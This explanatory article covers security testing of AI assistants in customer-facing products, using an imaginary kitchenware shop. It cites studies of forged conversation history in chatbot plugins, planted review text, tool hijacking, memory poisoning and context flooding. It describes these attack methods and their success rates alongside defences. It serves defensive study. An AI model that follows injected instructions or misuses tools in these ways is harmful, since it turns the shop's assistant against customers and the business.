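# Security testing of AI features in customer-facing products

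## What is an attack surface, and what changes when a product includes AI?

Security testing of AI features means attacking a product that contains a language model, with the owner's permission, to learn what a hostile customer could make it do. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and generates text in reply, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies offer LLMs to the public as support chatbots, shopping assistants and agents that look up orders or pay refunds. Small businesses use them too, because a ready-made plugin costs little and needs no AI expertise. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025) found the code of 17 such plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 the following April. Some of those chatbots did not work; in a manual check of 200 sites, 125 had one that answered.

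### A web shop without AI

In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" the system.

An imaginary online shop sells kitchenware. Its login form accepts a name and a password, so an attacker can try to guess passwords. Its search box passes the customer's words to a database, and if the programmer pasted them straight into the query, a customer can type something that the database runs as a command. This is called SQL injection, after the language used for database queries. The results page repeats the search words, and if the shop's code fails to encode them, a browser may run them as a script, which is called cross-site scripting. The order page will show order 1041 to anyone who asks for it, unless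 the server checks whose order it is.

These problems are old and have known fixes. Each field is meant for one kind of input, and the code behind it does the same thing every time, so a tester can list the fields and work through them. *Identify application entry points (OTG-INFO-006)*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends mapping the attack surface this way before any thorough testing.

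### The shop adds an assistant

Now the shop adds an AI assistant. At first, customers type into a chat box, and the model answers from its training and a page of instructions. A few months later, the shop connects a knowledge base of help pages, product descriptions and customer reviews. It then starts showing replies as formatted text with clickable links. Next, it adds two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. Finally, the shop gives the assistant a memory for storing notes about a customer and reading them at the next visit. Each addition opens new routes for an attacker, even though customers still see the same chat box.

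### One message, start to finish

Suppose the tools are in place, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. Her browser sends the message to the shop's server, where ordinary software builds the model's input. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as a polite tone, a 30-day limit on refunds and a ban on discussing rival shops. The software then adds the conversation so far, which it has to resend with every call because the model keeps nothing between calls.

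The software then searches the knowledge base for passages that match the complaint and adds the best ones, perhaps the returns policy and two reviews of the same kettle. This step is called retrieval, and the whole technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system prompt, conversation, retrieved text and tool results make up the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers.

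The model can answer in words or with a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a function. Here the call would specify an order lookup and the order number. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes what happens next: the software runs the function, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. A model that chooses and makes tool calls over several such rounds to reach a goal is an agent. The model only writes the requests, which are carried out by a separate program that has the access to orders and money that the model lacks.

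The model's final reply goes to the customer's browser, and the shop should trust it no more than text typed into the search box. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, a blog post by a security consultancy, describes the model as "a two-way trust boundary". An attacker who can steer the output may be able to put a script in it, and if the shop displays the reply without encoding it, the result is the same cross-site scripting as before.

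A shop can also install a guardrail, which is a filter or second model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Guardrails catch a good deal of crude abuse, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that an attacker can evade them by changing the wording, formatting or language of a message while keeping its meaning.

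### Who outranks whom

Every message in the context carries a role label, and the labels are meant to tell the model how much authority the words have.

| Part of the context | Who wrote the words | Proper role |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's developer | System |
| The customer's messages | The customer | User |
| Earlier replies | The model | Assistant |
| Retrieved help pages and reviews | Shop staff, suppliers, strangers | Tool |
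| Result of an order lookup | The shop's database, including notes that customers typed into it | Tool |

OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages and calls the shop's instructions "developer" messages, while much of the research literature treats the two as one category. The *Model Spec* gives OpenAI's rules the most authority, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Tool results and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default, so the model should use them as information and ignore any instructions they contain, unless OpenAI, the developer or the user has told it otherwise.

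Providers train this ranking into their models. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed it by analogy with operating systems, which reserve their most powerful mode for trusted code. The paper argued that language models ran every instruction as if in that mode, whoever wrote it, and proposed training them to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that ordinary training data also reinforce the ranking, because the responses in those data almost always obey the instructions that follow a system prompt.

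The shop's software assigns the label. If it labels a stranger's review "system", the model will tend to give the review as much weight as the shop's own instructions. In experiments modelled on real website chatbots, Kaya and colleagues found that planted text could make the chatbot do unauthorised work, such as writing code, in 25–100% of cases when the software broke the role boundaries, compared with 0–25% when the boundaries were intact.

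Correct labels don't guarantee that a model will follow the right instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) contains 2,323 test scenarios in which two instructions conflict. In some, the system prompt forbade something, such as a certain word, and the user asked for it anyway. In others, the user set a harmless task and a tool result contained a stray instruction. Across 32 model configurations, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of tests on average, and the user over the tool result in 69.6%. Overall scores for single configurations ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the averages are a poor guide to the particular model a shop has bought. All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, an AI security vendor. The gap between the two averages is the more useful finding, because strangers can write text that ends up in tool results. Several models were also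 better at resisting unauthorised tool actions than orders to change the language or facts of an answer. If that carries over to the kitchenware shop, a planted review is more likely to misinform the next buyer than to trigger a refund.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation that comes up in real use.

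### Instructions and data in one channel

A model receives role labels as tokens in the same stream as the rest of its input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models represent these roles internally. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the classifiers to text whose label and style disagreed, text that sounded like a user's registered as a user's, even under a tool label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that worked) rose from 2% where the classifiers showed the least confusion to 70% where they showed the most. That result alone shows only a correlation, but in a related attack, rewriting the hostile texts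 to remove the imitated style while keeping the content reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers know how to fix with parameterised queries. These send the command and the customer's words separately, so the database engine never treats the words as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they predict the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

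A designer also can't simply forbid the model to act on anything it retrieves. An assistant that ignored every instruction in the shop's help pages would be hard to hijack through them, but it wouldn't be very useful. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) observes that the same words can be an instruction or data, depending on the context. For example, the shop's returns policy may contain the line "ask for a photo of the damage". This is information when a customer wants to know how returns work, but when the assistant is handling her claim, it is an instruction the shop wants the assistant to follow. The *Model Spec* allows for such cases by letting developers and users give a document authority.

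David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and the evidence so far supports him. The best configuration that McCauley and colleagues tested still failed about 2% of tests, whereas a parameterised query has no failure rate of that kind. Those tests used a fixed set of scenarios, while a real attacker can keep rewording the attack and trying again.

The shop therefore has to limit damage with ordinary code outside the model. Include Security advises testers to assume that a user can reach anything the model can read or do. It gives the example of a support chatbot that can reset a customer's security token, and whose system prompt tells it to do so only for the person asking. One customer claims to speak for another, and the chatbot resets the wrong token. The kitchenware shop would make the same mistake if it relied only on a line in the system prompt saying "refund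 only the customer's own orders". The refund program itself should check the order against the customer's login, which the model cannot alter.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a product review.

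A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its provider's safety rules, for example by giving instructions for a weapon. Kaya and colleagues distinguish it from injection by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves a trusted provider and a user who wants to get past the provider's safeguards. Injection adds a third party, the developer, whose product stands between the other two. The provider and developer are trusted, and the untrusted party is either the user or an outside source of content.

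This is why an injected instruction can look innocent. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a customer who orders a car dealer's chatbot to sell him a car for $1. Such a sale would break only the dealer's rules, not the provider's safety rules. Indirect injection also changes who gets hurt. If an attacker puts an instruction in a product review, an honest customer who asks about a kettle a week later gets the bad answer.

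Researchers draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, or its goal. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) separates them by rank. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction is meant to override the system's instruction to be safe, while in an injection, a tool result overrides the user. For a company with a chatbot, the division by trust is more useful because it shows whose rule was broken. The company can reasonably expect its model provider to work on jailbreaks, but only the company knows its refund policy and which outsiders can write to its knowledge base.

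### Penetration tests and red teams

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and exploit security flaws in a defined system. Before it starts, the client and tester agree on the scope, meaning which components to attack and how many hours to spend. For AI features, Include Security bases the hours on what the model can access. A chatbot that only quotes public help pages takes little time to test, while one that can change customers' accounts takes much more.

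A red team imitates a real adversary. It pursues a goal, such as getting hold of the customer database, by any route the rules of the exercise permit, and often only a few people in the target organisation know about the exercise. Computer security borrowed the name from military exercises in which a red side played the enemy. AI laboratories borrowed it in turn, and by 2022 they were using it for writing hostile prompts to draw harmful answers out of a model. AI red teaming has since come to mean adversarial testing of an AI system for both security failures and harmful behaviour, so it covers more kinds of failure than a penetration test. A red team testing the kitchenware assistant would report a racist joke as well as a refund paid to the wrong person.

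## How does each added AI component enlarge the attack surface?

A tester of the kitchenware assistant has to find its sources and sinks. A *source* is a place where untrusted text reaches the model, such as the chat box. A *sink* is an effect that the model's output can have, such as a line on the customer's screen or a refund. An attack needs a source, a sink and a path between them. Because the model reads its whole context at once, text from any source may influence any sink the model can reach.

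Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers for *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* and found that a simple chatbot has a single attack route, from the user's input to the model's output. Memory, tools and outside data add the other routes. The shop's assistant gains these components one at a time.

### Chat input and stored conversation

In the first version, the customer's message is the only source and the text of the reply is the only sink. Attackers see the results on their own screens, so they gain little beyond perhaps the wording of the system prompt, an embarrassing screenshot, or free use of a model that the shop pays for. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of agent attack surfaces, includes "denial of cash" among attackers' goals, meaning running up the bill with prompts that loop or produce very long outputs. Limits on message length, messages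 per customer and monthly spending keep the cost down. The shop should put nothing in the system prompt that must stay secret.

The stored conversation is easier to overlook. Some chat software keeps the transcript in the customer's browser and sends all of it back with each new message. A customer can edit that transcript to add a fake reply in which the assistant agreed to a discount, or a line labelled "system". Kaya and colleagues found in their experiments that planted text was far more effective when role boundaries were broken in this way. The shop should keep the transcript on its own server and check that each conversation belongs to the person asking for it, just as it does for order 1041.

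*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes "context flooding", in which an attacker chats harmlessly until the conversation no longer fits in the context window. If the software makes room by cutting the oldest text, it may cut the developer's safety instructions, and the attacker then sends the harmful request. Software that always keeps the system prompt and trims only the conversation avoids this.

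### A guardrail model

The shop may now add a guardrail model, which reads the same hostile text as the assistant, so attackers can try to fool it too. If they get a message past it, they are no better off than without it. They may gain more by making it block legitimate questions. Once the guardrail also checks retrieved text, an attacker could post a kettle review that looks like an attack and stop the assistant from answering anyone who asks about the kettle.

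The shop's code should accept only "allow" or "block" from the guardrail, and the guardrail needs no access to orders or money. Staff should see what it blocks so they notice when honest customers can't get an answer. If another company runs the guardrail, customers' messages also go to that company, and the shop has to vet it too.

### The knowledge base

When the shop connects its customer reviews, it adds a second source, through which an attacker can reach other customers. Kim and colleagues distinguish indirect prompt injection from "malicious data injection", in which the attacker supplies false information and the system uses it. For example, a review might claim that the shop now accepts returns at a new address, which belongs to the attacker. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text doesn't stop the assistant from repeating that address, because the review contains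 no instruction.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list one precondition for poisoning a knowledge base: the ability to change its contents. Only a few employees can do this at a company that indexes just its own manuals, but the kitchenware shop also indexes reviews, so anyone who can post one can do it. Planted text stays in the index until somebody removes it, and may have no effect for months until a customer asks a question that retrieves it. Moderating reviews and accepting them only from buyers will slow attackers down. If the shop also stores the author and date with each passage, staff can trace a bad answer to the planted text and delete that text.

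Retrieval can also leak confidential documents. Suppose an employee loads supplier prices and internal memos into the knowledge base that holds the help pages. The search picks passages by how well they match the question, so without an access rule it will return a memo to a customer as readily as a help page. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare this to the old web flaw in which a server returns any record whose number the visitor supplies. The established fix is to apply the access rule in the search itself, before any text reaches the model.

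### Rendered output and the staff console

When the shop's replies change from plain text to formatted text, they can include links that appear to come from the shop but lead to a fake login page. Images are worse because the browser fetches them automatically. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's details, the browser sends those details to the server without a click. Kim and colleagues rank interfaces from plain text, through image previews, to interactive web elements, and note that richer interfaces open more routes for attack.

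The shop's employees read the same conversations in a staff console, an internal page where they take over difficult cases. A script that runs there uses the employee's browser and login, so the attacker could reach other customers' records or approve refunds even if the assistant has no tools. A tester who looks only at the public website will miss this.

The shop needs to apply the encoding it already uses on its search page to each display separately, since different programmers may have written the two displays. It can also block images and links from any domain but its own. The assistant now has two sources and three sinks (the reply text, the customer's browser and the staff console), which makes six possible paths from source to sink.

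### Tools and their credentials

The shop adds tools to look up orders, pay refunds and send e-mail. Each tool is a new sink, and the order lookup also adds a new source, because order records contain notes that people typed. A gift buyer could write a note that the model reads weeks later, when the recipient asks where the parcel is.

Kim and colleagues distinguish tools that only fetch information from tools that change something. The refund tool is in the second, more dangerous group. The lookup tool only fetches information, but it puts private details into the context, and the e-mail tool can then send them to a stranger. Testers therefore need to try tools in combination, since tools that each pass their own test may still leak data together.

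Each tool works with a credential, such as a password or key for the order database. Shops often issue one key that opens every order, because the software serves every customer. This can create what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) traces the problem to authority that is available for any request, whoever made it. If the lookup tool uses such a key, a stranger who controls a few sentences of the context may be able to read anyone's order.

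Simple restrictions on each component work whatever the model writes. The lookup tool should get a credential that covers one customer for one session. The refund program should check the order, the amount and whether the shop has already paid the refund. The e-mail tool should take no address from the model and send only to the address on the account.

The tools also need to check their inputs. If the lookup tool pastes an order number from the model straight into a database query, an attacker can inject SQL through the model, just as they could through the shop's search box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that could let an attacker run code on the host machine.

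### Memory

Memory is both a sink and a source. The assistant writes a note during one visit and reads it at the next.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes how attackers can get an agent to generate harmful text and save it in its own notes. In the shop, a planted review might lead the assistant to note that a customer has standing approval for refunds. The note would remain after a moderator deleted the review. A test that ends with the conversation would also pass, because the assistant would not yet have granted an improper refund.

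Some experimental evidence suggests that models rely too heavily on their memories. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested attacks on agents under different memory conditions, with 80 runs for each, and found that a record of an earlier successful attack could make a new one more likely to succeed. The paper conjectures that models give more weight to their history than to the labels on incoming messages. Its finer comparisons rest on groups of 20 runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

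An assistant that keeps one memory store for everybody may also repeat one customer's details to another. Deleting those details may not remove them immediately. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that vector databases, which search text by similarity of meaning, often just mark a record as deleted until a resource-intensive clean-up removes it. The shop should therefore keep a separate store for each login, set an expiry date and limit notes to a few fields, such as preferred language and type of hob. It should never treat a note as permission for a refund.

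### Outside platforms and tool servers

A small shop will probably rent its chatbot from a platform and connect it to tools that other companies run. A tool server is a program that offers these tools to models, often through a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

The server supplies a description of what each tool does, which goes into the model's context before the customer types anything. Kim and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's name or description, or put hostile code in the tool itself. The supplier also holds credentials for the shop's systems. Even if the shop is careful, a break-in at the platform could expose the conversations and keys of all the platform's clients at once.

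A tool needs more than one review, because the supplier can change it with the next update. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose an inventory of each agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials and approval steps, which a program can compare between releases. They drew up inventories for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their program identified the type of every change. But they made these changes in the inventories themselves, and the method can't detect when a supplier alters a tool without declaring it. The shop should also keep using the version it has reviewed, where the supplier allows that, and issue credentials with narrow permissions that it can revoke quickly.

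### Further agents

A larger shop might have one agent talk to customers, another handle refunds and a third deal with suppliers. Messages from one agent are then a source for any agent that receives them, and the ability to hand over a task is a new sink.

The main danger is that the origin of text gets lost when one agent passes it to another. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical government complaints system in which one agent summarises a complaint for another. The summary includes an order from an attachment to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees, and the second agent can't tell this order from the official's own instructions. The researchers propose software that keeps text labelled with its origin and, at each handover, gives the receiving agent only rights that the sending agent already holds. In the example, the sending agent has no right to pay refunds, so the receiving agent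 can't acquire that right.

Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how the risk of an unauthorised action grows with the number of handovers in a chain. If each handover has probability *p* of asking for more authority than the task allows, and nothing stops it, the chance of an unauthorised action after *k* handovers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 8%, that gives 8% after one handover, 22.1% after three and 48.7% after eight. If software refuses 95% of the excessive requests, the figure for eight handovers drops to 3.16%. The inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that handovers are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is not true when a single attacker controls the text at the start of the chain.

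### Counting the shop's paths

Leaving out the guardrail, the outside suppliers and the further agents, the shop's paths multiply like this:

| Stage | New sources | New sinks | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Customer's message | Reply text | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Knowledge base | Customer reviews | None | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Formatted replies and staff console | None | Customer's browser, staff console | 2 × 3 = 6 |
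| Tools | Order notes | Lookup, refund, e-mail | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Memory | Stored notes | Writing a note | 4 × 7 = 28 |

The table provides a list of pairs to test. Its count illustrates possible paths but does not measure risk. A customer's message that affects only her own reply counts as much as a stranger's review that triggers a refund. The total also depends on which sources the tester distrusts. If suppliers write the product descriptions and the shop counts those as a fifth untrusted source, the total rises from 28 to 35.

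It also shows how many paths a restriction removes. Suppose the shop's software withdraws all three tools whenever a review is in the context. That removes the three paths from reviews to lookup, refund and e-mail, leaving 15 of the 18 paths before memory is added, or 25 of the 28 afterwards. The restriction would sometimes be inconvenient. When the customer with the cracked kettle wrote in, retrieval added two reviews to the context, so the assistant couldn't have paid her refund until the software removed them. That inconvenience seems acceptable, since a refund depends on the returns policy and the order, not on reviews.

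The rule has two gaps, though. If the assistant quoted a review in an earlier reply, the words stay in the conversation after the review is gone, so the software has to treat that reply as review text too. And a review that can't reach the refund tool today may still cause a note to be saved to memory, and that note reaches the refund tool next month. Blocking memory writes along with the tools removes a fourth path and closes the second gap.

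### Product or sum?

Darapaneni and colleagues claim that the attack surface grows with the product of the added components, not their sum. Wibowo and Polyzos argue more cautiously that every new capability adds attack surface, and Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security. Neither survey gives a rate of growth. Darapaneni and colleagues base their claim on how the components connect, and nobody in these surveys has measured the growth.

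The argument holds for the shop's assistant as built. From the first stage to the last, the combined number of sources and sinks rises from 2 to 11, while the number of paths rises from 1 to 28. Because a single model reads everything and can call everything, each new tool adds a path from every existing source, and each new source adds a path to every existing sink. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that when agents rely on one controlling model, a failure in one component compromises the whole workflow.

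Multiplying sources by sinks, however, counts every pairing, including some that an attacker may be unable to use. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's table of attack routes lists preconditions for each route. An attack through memory needs a memory that the attacker can get text into, and an attack through a cloud service typically needs a credential with overly broad permissions. If the precondition is missing, the source and the sink still exist, but the attacker has no path between them.

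The shop could go further and split its assistant before adding memory. One model would read reviews and give product advice, with no tools. Another would handle orders and receive no reviews. Reviews would then reach three sinks, and customers' messages and order notes would reach six each, for a total of 15 paths, the same as under the rule about withdrawing tools. If every source had its own model and its own few sinks, each addition would add only its own paths to the total.

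Isolation fails if the separated parts share anything. If both models use the same memory, or the advice model sends summaries to the order model, a review can again reach the refund tool, now in two steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) accounts for such chains by classifying an attack under more than one layer when, for example, an injection in one layer leads to poisoned memory in another. In the undivided assistant, three outside sources can each get a note into memory, and memory can affect six other sinks, so there are 18 two-step routes in addition to the 28 direct paths. Multiplying sources by sinks can therefore undercount the routes in a system with memory, as well as overcount them.

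### Weighing damage against effort

Security researchers were trying to assess attack routes long before customer-facing products had chatbots. Michael Howard of Microsoft first listed the Windows features that attackers often used and gave each a weight. Howard, Pincus and Wing developed this into a count of a system's "attack opportunities" in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. This method's weakness was that an expert had to choose both the features and the weights. Manadhata and Wing (2005) set out a more systematic measure in *An Attack Surface Metric*, a Carnegie Mellon University report, and the journal paper of the same name followed in 2011.

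They start with everything an attacker could use to send data into a system or get data out. *Methods* are functions in the code, *channels* are connections such as network sockets, and *data items* are things such as files that the attacker and the system can both reach. For each one, they divide the damage it could do by the effort an attacker needs to use it, and then add up the ratios:

Attack surface = (Σ damage ÷ effort over methods, Σ damage ÷ effort over channels, Σ damage ÷ effort over data items)

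The result is three separate totals. Tamimi and Lee (2018) explain in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a method's damage score depends on the privileges it runs with, and the attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must first obtain.

Suppose the shop's refund function has a damage score of 10 and an effort score of 1, because anyone can use it. It contributes 10 to the total for methods. If the shop requires a login and that raises the effort to 2, the contribution falls to 5. If the shop also caps refunds and that cuts the damage score to 4, the contribution falls to 2. The path count would not change, because the refund tool is still there.

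In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011), Manadhata and Wing note that an attacker can send data into a system indirectly, by writing to a file that the system reads later. A customer review would count as a data item under their metric, but the metric does not measure how readily a model follows instructions in the data it reads. Posting a review requires the same access rights whichever model the shop uses, although the models that McCauley and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they followed the right instruction.

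Manadhata and Wing use the metric only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same program. The shop could compare this month's assistant with last month's, but it would learn little from a single score. A high score means that an attacker who finds a flaw is likely to do more damage with less effort, but the code may still have few flaws.

A well-known objection to any measure of this kind is that reducing the attack surface doesn't necessarily improve security. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, give the example of uninstalling security software. The metric counts the openings that a protective component adds but not the attacks it stops. The shop's guardrail has functions that receive text, a connection to the assistant and perhaps a file of rules, so removing it could lower all three totals even though more abuse would get through.

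Tamimi and Lee's version, designed for systems such as power grids, partly addresses this. It scores a program's exposure as the number of its methods divided by one plus the number of protections in place, from a list of five. A program with 12 methods scores 12 with no protections and 2 with all five. Protection now lowers the score, but only because the formula assumes that each item on the list is equally useful. To score a guardrail accurately, the shop would have to test it with attacks and measure how many it stops.

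Field data support the objection. Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014), in *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, analysed nearly 300 million intrusion reports from more than six million computers. Attackers had exploited no more than 35% of the publicly known vulnerabilities in any product studied. Across all the products the share was 15%, according to Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, in a summary titled *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*. He adds that the share fell noticeably after Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10 each gained an extra component, a sandbox that contains malicious code in a restricted area. Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old features, so the sandbox may not be the only reason for the fall.

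Those percentages describe desktop software from before chatbots were common, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for AI assistants. They do show that attackers can use far fewer paths than are available. But testing only the paths in use is risky because, as Pendleton and colleagues warn, attackers may later turn to paths they once ignored. For example, attackers had little reason to hide instructions for a language model in a product review until shops began feeding reviews to language models.

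## What has been found in deployed customer-facing AI?

Researchers have found most of the imaginary kitchenware shop's weak points in real products. A survey of chatbot plugins on thousands of small websites gives a rough idea of how common certain flaws are. The rest of the evidence comes from security researchers who each closely examined one product. Their cases show in detail what can go wrong, but not how often such flaws occur or how often criminals use them, because the researchers publish the finds that make good stories and many work for firms that sell protection.

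### Forged conversations

Kaya and colleagues installed all 17 plugins from their study on a test site, filled the site with product pages and watched the traffic between browser and server. They left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, so their results describe the cheap end of the market. But local governments, universities and international airports also use these plugins.

Eight of the plugins, running on about 8,000 sites, accepted whatever conversation history the visitor's browser sent them, so a visitor could rewrite the conversation, as in the kitchenware shop's first version. All eight accepted forged "assistant" messages, and seven also accepted forged "system" messages. None of them showed the forgeries in the site owner's dashboard, so owners had little chance of noticing.

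The mistake itself is ordinary. Web programmers have long known that a server shouldn't trust data the customer can edit.

The researchers tested how much a forged label helps an attacker by trying to obtain the system prompts of chatbots on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one attempt succeeded on 219 of the 300 sites.

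The researchers could not compare the leaks with the original instructions. They counted a reply as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like a developer's instructions, and a model can invent such sentences. Most of the leaks were probably genuine, though, because 76% closely matched templates that the plugin's maker and others provide. Few contained anything secret, for the same reason. The leaks did little damage, but they showed that forged labels work on live products.

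About 97% of the prompts instructed the chatbot to refuse questions outside its job, which suggests that site owners didn't want to pay for a general-purpose assistant that visitors could use for free.

Most of these chatbots could only reply to messages, but that was changing. In April 2025, the researchers found 144 chatbots with active tools among the customers of the most popular plugin, which had introduced tools only two months earlier. Owners had built their own tools for 42 of them, and leaked descriptions suggested that these tools could look up orders, access databases and recover passwords. The researchers did not test them because doing so might have changed real customers' data.

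### Stricter instructions and their limits

Most site owners can rewrite the system prompt, though not the plugin itself. Kaya and colleagues tested how much rewriting the prompt helps, using a simulated chatbot for a water bottle seller.

They used 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released between 2024 and mid-2025, and three system prompts based on those they had collected. The basic prompt gave the chatbot a job but set no firm limits. The hardened prompt also told it to refuse tasks unrelated to that job. The third was the hardened prompt with an explicit ban on writing code.

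The attacks had three goals:

- **Prompt extraction:** get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt.
- **Task hijacking:** get it to write a short program, as a stand-in for any work the owner hasn't agreed to pay for.
- **Tool hijacking:** misuse a tool that posts alerts to the company's internal chat, so that it sends a link of the attacker's choosing to a channel the whole company reads.

The researchers placed the attacker's text in a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message, and ran each combination 10 times per model. Only OpenAI's five models accept extra system messages, so the "forged system" rows cover five models and the others cover all 11. The table gives the average share of runs in which the attack worked.

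| Goal | Where the attacker's text was | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Forged system message | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| | Forged assistant message | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| | User message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Task hijacking | Forged system message | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| | Forged assistant message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| | User message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
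| Tool hijacking | Forged system message | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| | Forged assistant message | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| | User message | 37% | 38% | 37% |

For task hijacking, these averages run from 15% to 98% with forged labels and from 0% to 10% without them. The paper's introduction gives different ranges, 25–100% with forged labels and 0–25% without.

Hardened prompts helped against task hijacking. An attacker who could only type in the chat box never got a chatbot with a hardened prompt to write a program. The attack still worked fairly often with forged labels, so fixing the plugin and hardening the prompt each provided part of the protection.

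Stricter prompts did not protect against tool hijacking. They made no difference to attacks from the chat box, and attacks with forged labels succeeded more often under them. On GPT-4o, for example, a forged system message never hijacked the tool under the basic prompt but did so in all 20 runs under the two stricter ones. The experiment doesn't show why hijacking increased, but the lack of protection is easier to explain. A plugin describes each tool in a separate block of instructions. The stricter prompts added nothing about how to use the tool, and a line such as "only discuss kitchenware" doesn't restrict where an alert may go.

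The 37% success rate for tool hijacking from the chat box is an average of two very different groups of models. The attack worked in all 120 runs on Google's three models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 4 of 210 runs on the other seven. The average is therefore a very poor guide to how vulnerable a particular shop's chatbot is.

By allowing forged messages, the plugin could also make a resistant model vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 misused the tool in 0 of 30 runs when the instruction came from the user, and in 30 of 30 when it came from a forged assistant message.

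The attacks were deliberately simple. The researchers wrote five versions of each and kept the one that worked best on a few of the models, but a determined attacker could try many more. Newer models may well do better or worse than the 11 tested. The forged-history flaw is in the plugin's code, so a newer model would not fix it.

### Customer reviews in the knowledge base

Fifteen of the 17 plugins could automatically collect text from the owner's website, and none of the 15 separated the owner's text from text written by customers. Seven put the collected text into the model's context under the system label, which gave customer reviews the same authority as text from the developer. Only one used the tool label, which carries the least authority.

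To find out whether chatbots on real sites use customer reviews in their answers, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. They asked the chatbot on each of those 36 sites why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

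The researchers planted nothing, so the 13 shops were exposed to attack, but no attack on them is known. More shops may have been exposed, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. All 100 shops used the same plugin, so the share may differ for other plugins.

The researchers tested the attack on their simulated shop. They posted a comment with a hidden purpose under a product, and an honest customer then asked the chatbot about that product. They counted the attack as successful if the chatbot searched the web for a rival brand and showed the customer the links.

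When the software put the comment under the tool label, the attack worked in 6–13% of runs on average, depending on the system prompt. When the software added the comment to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins do, it worked in 32–41%. The difference was largest on some of the more capable models. OpenAI's o4-mini carried out the planted order in 29 of 30 runs when the comment was part of the system prompt and in none of 30 when it was under the tool label. Kaya and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains, including text that shouldn't be there.

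Some plugins put markers around retrieved text to show where it begins and ends. The markers cut the attack success rate from 24–38% to 2–8% when the text came in its own system message, but hardly helped when it was inside the system prompt.

Even with the tool label, the hardened prompt and the markers, the attack worked in 9% of runs. Proper labels would remove most of the risk that the plugins added, but the risk inherent in language models would remain. The shop could avoid that risk by keeping reviews out of the knowledge base.

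### Two defences and the vendors' replies

A plugin that doesn't store the conversation on its own server can still block forged history by digitally signing each genuine message and rejecting unsigned messages.

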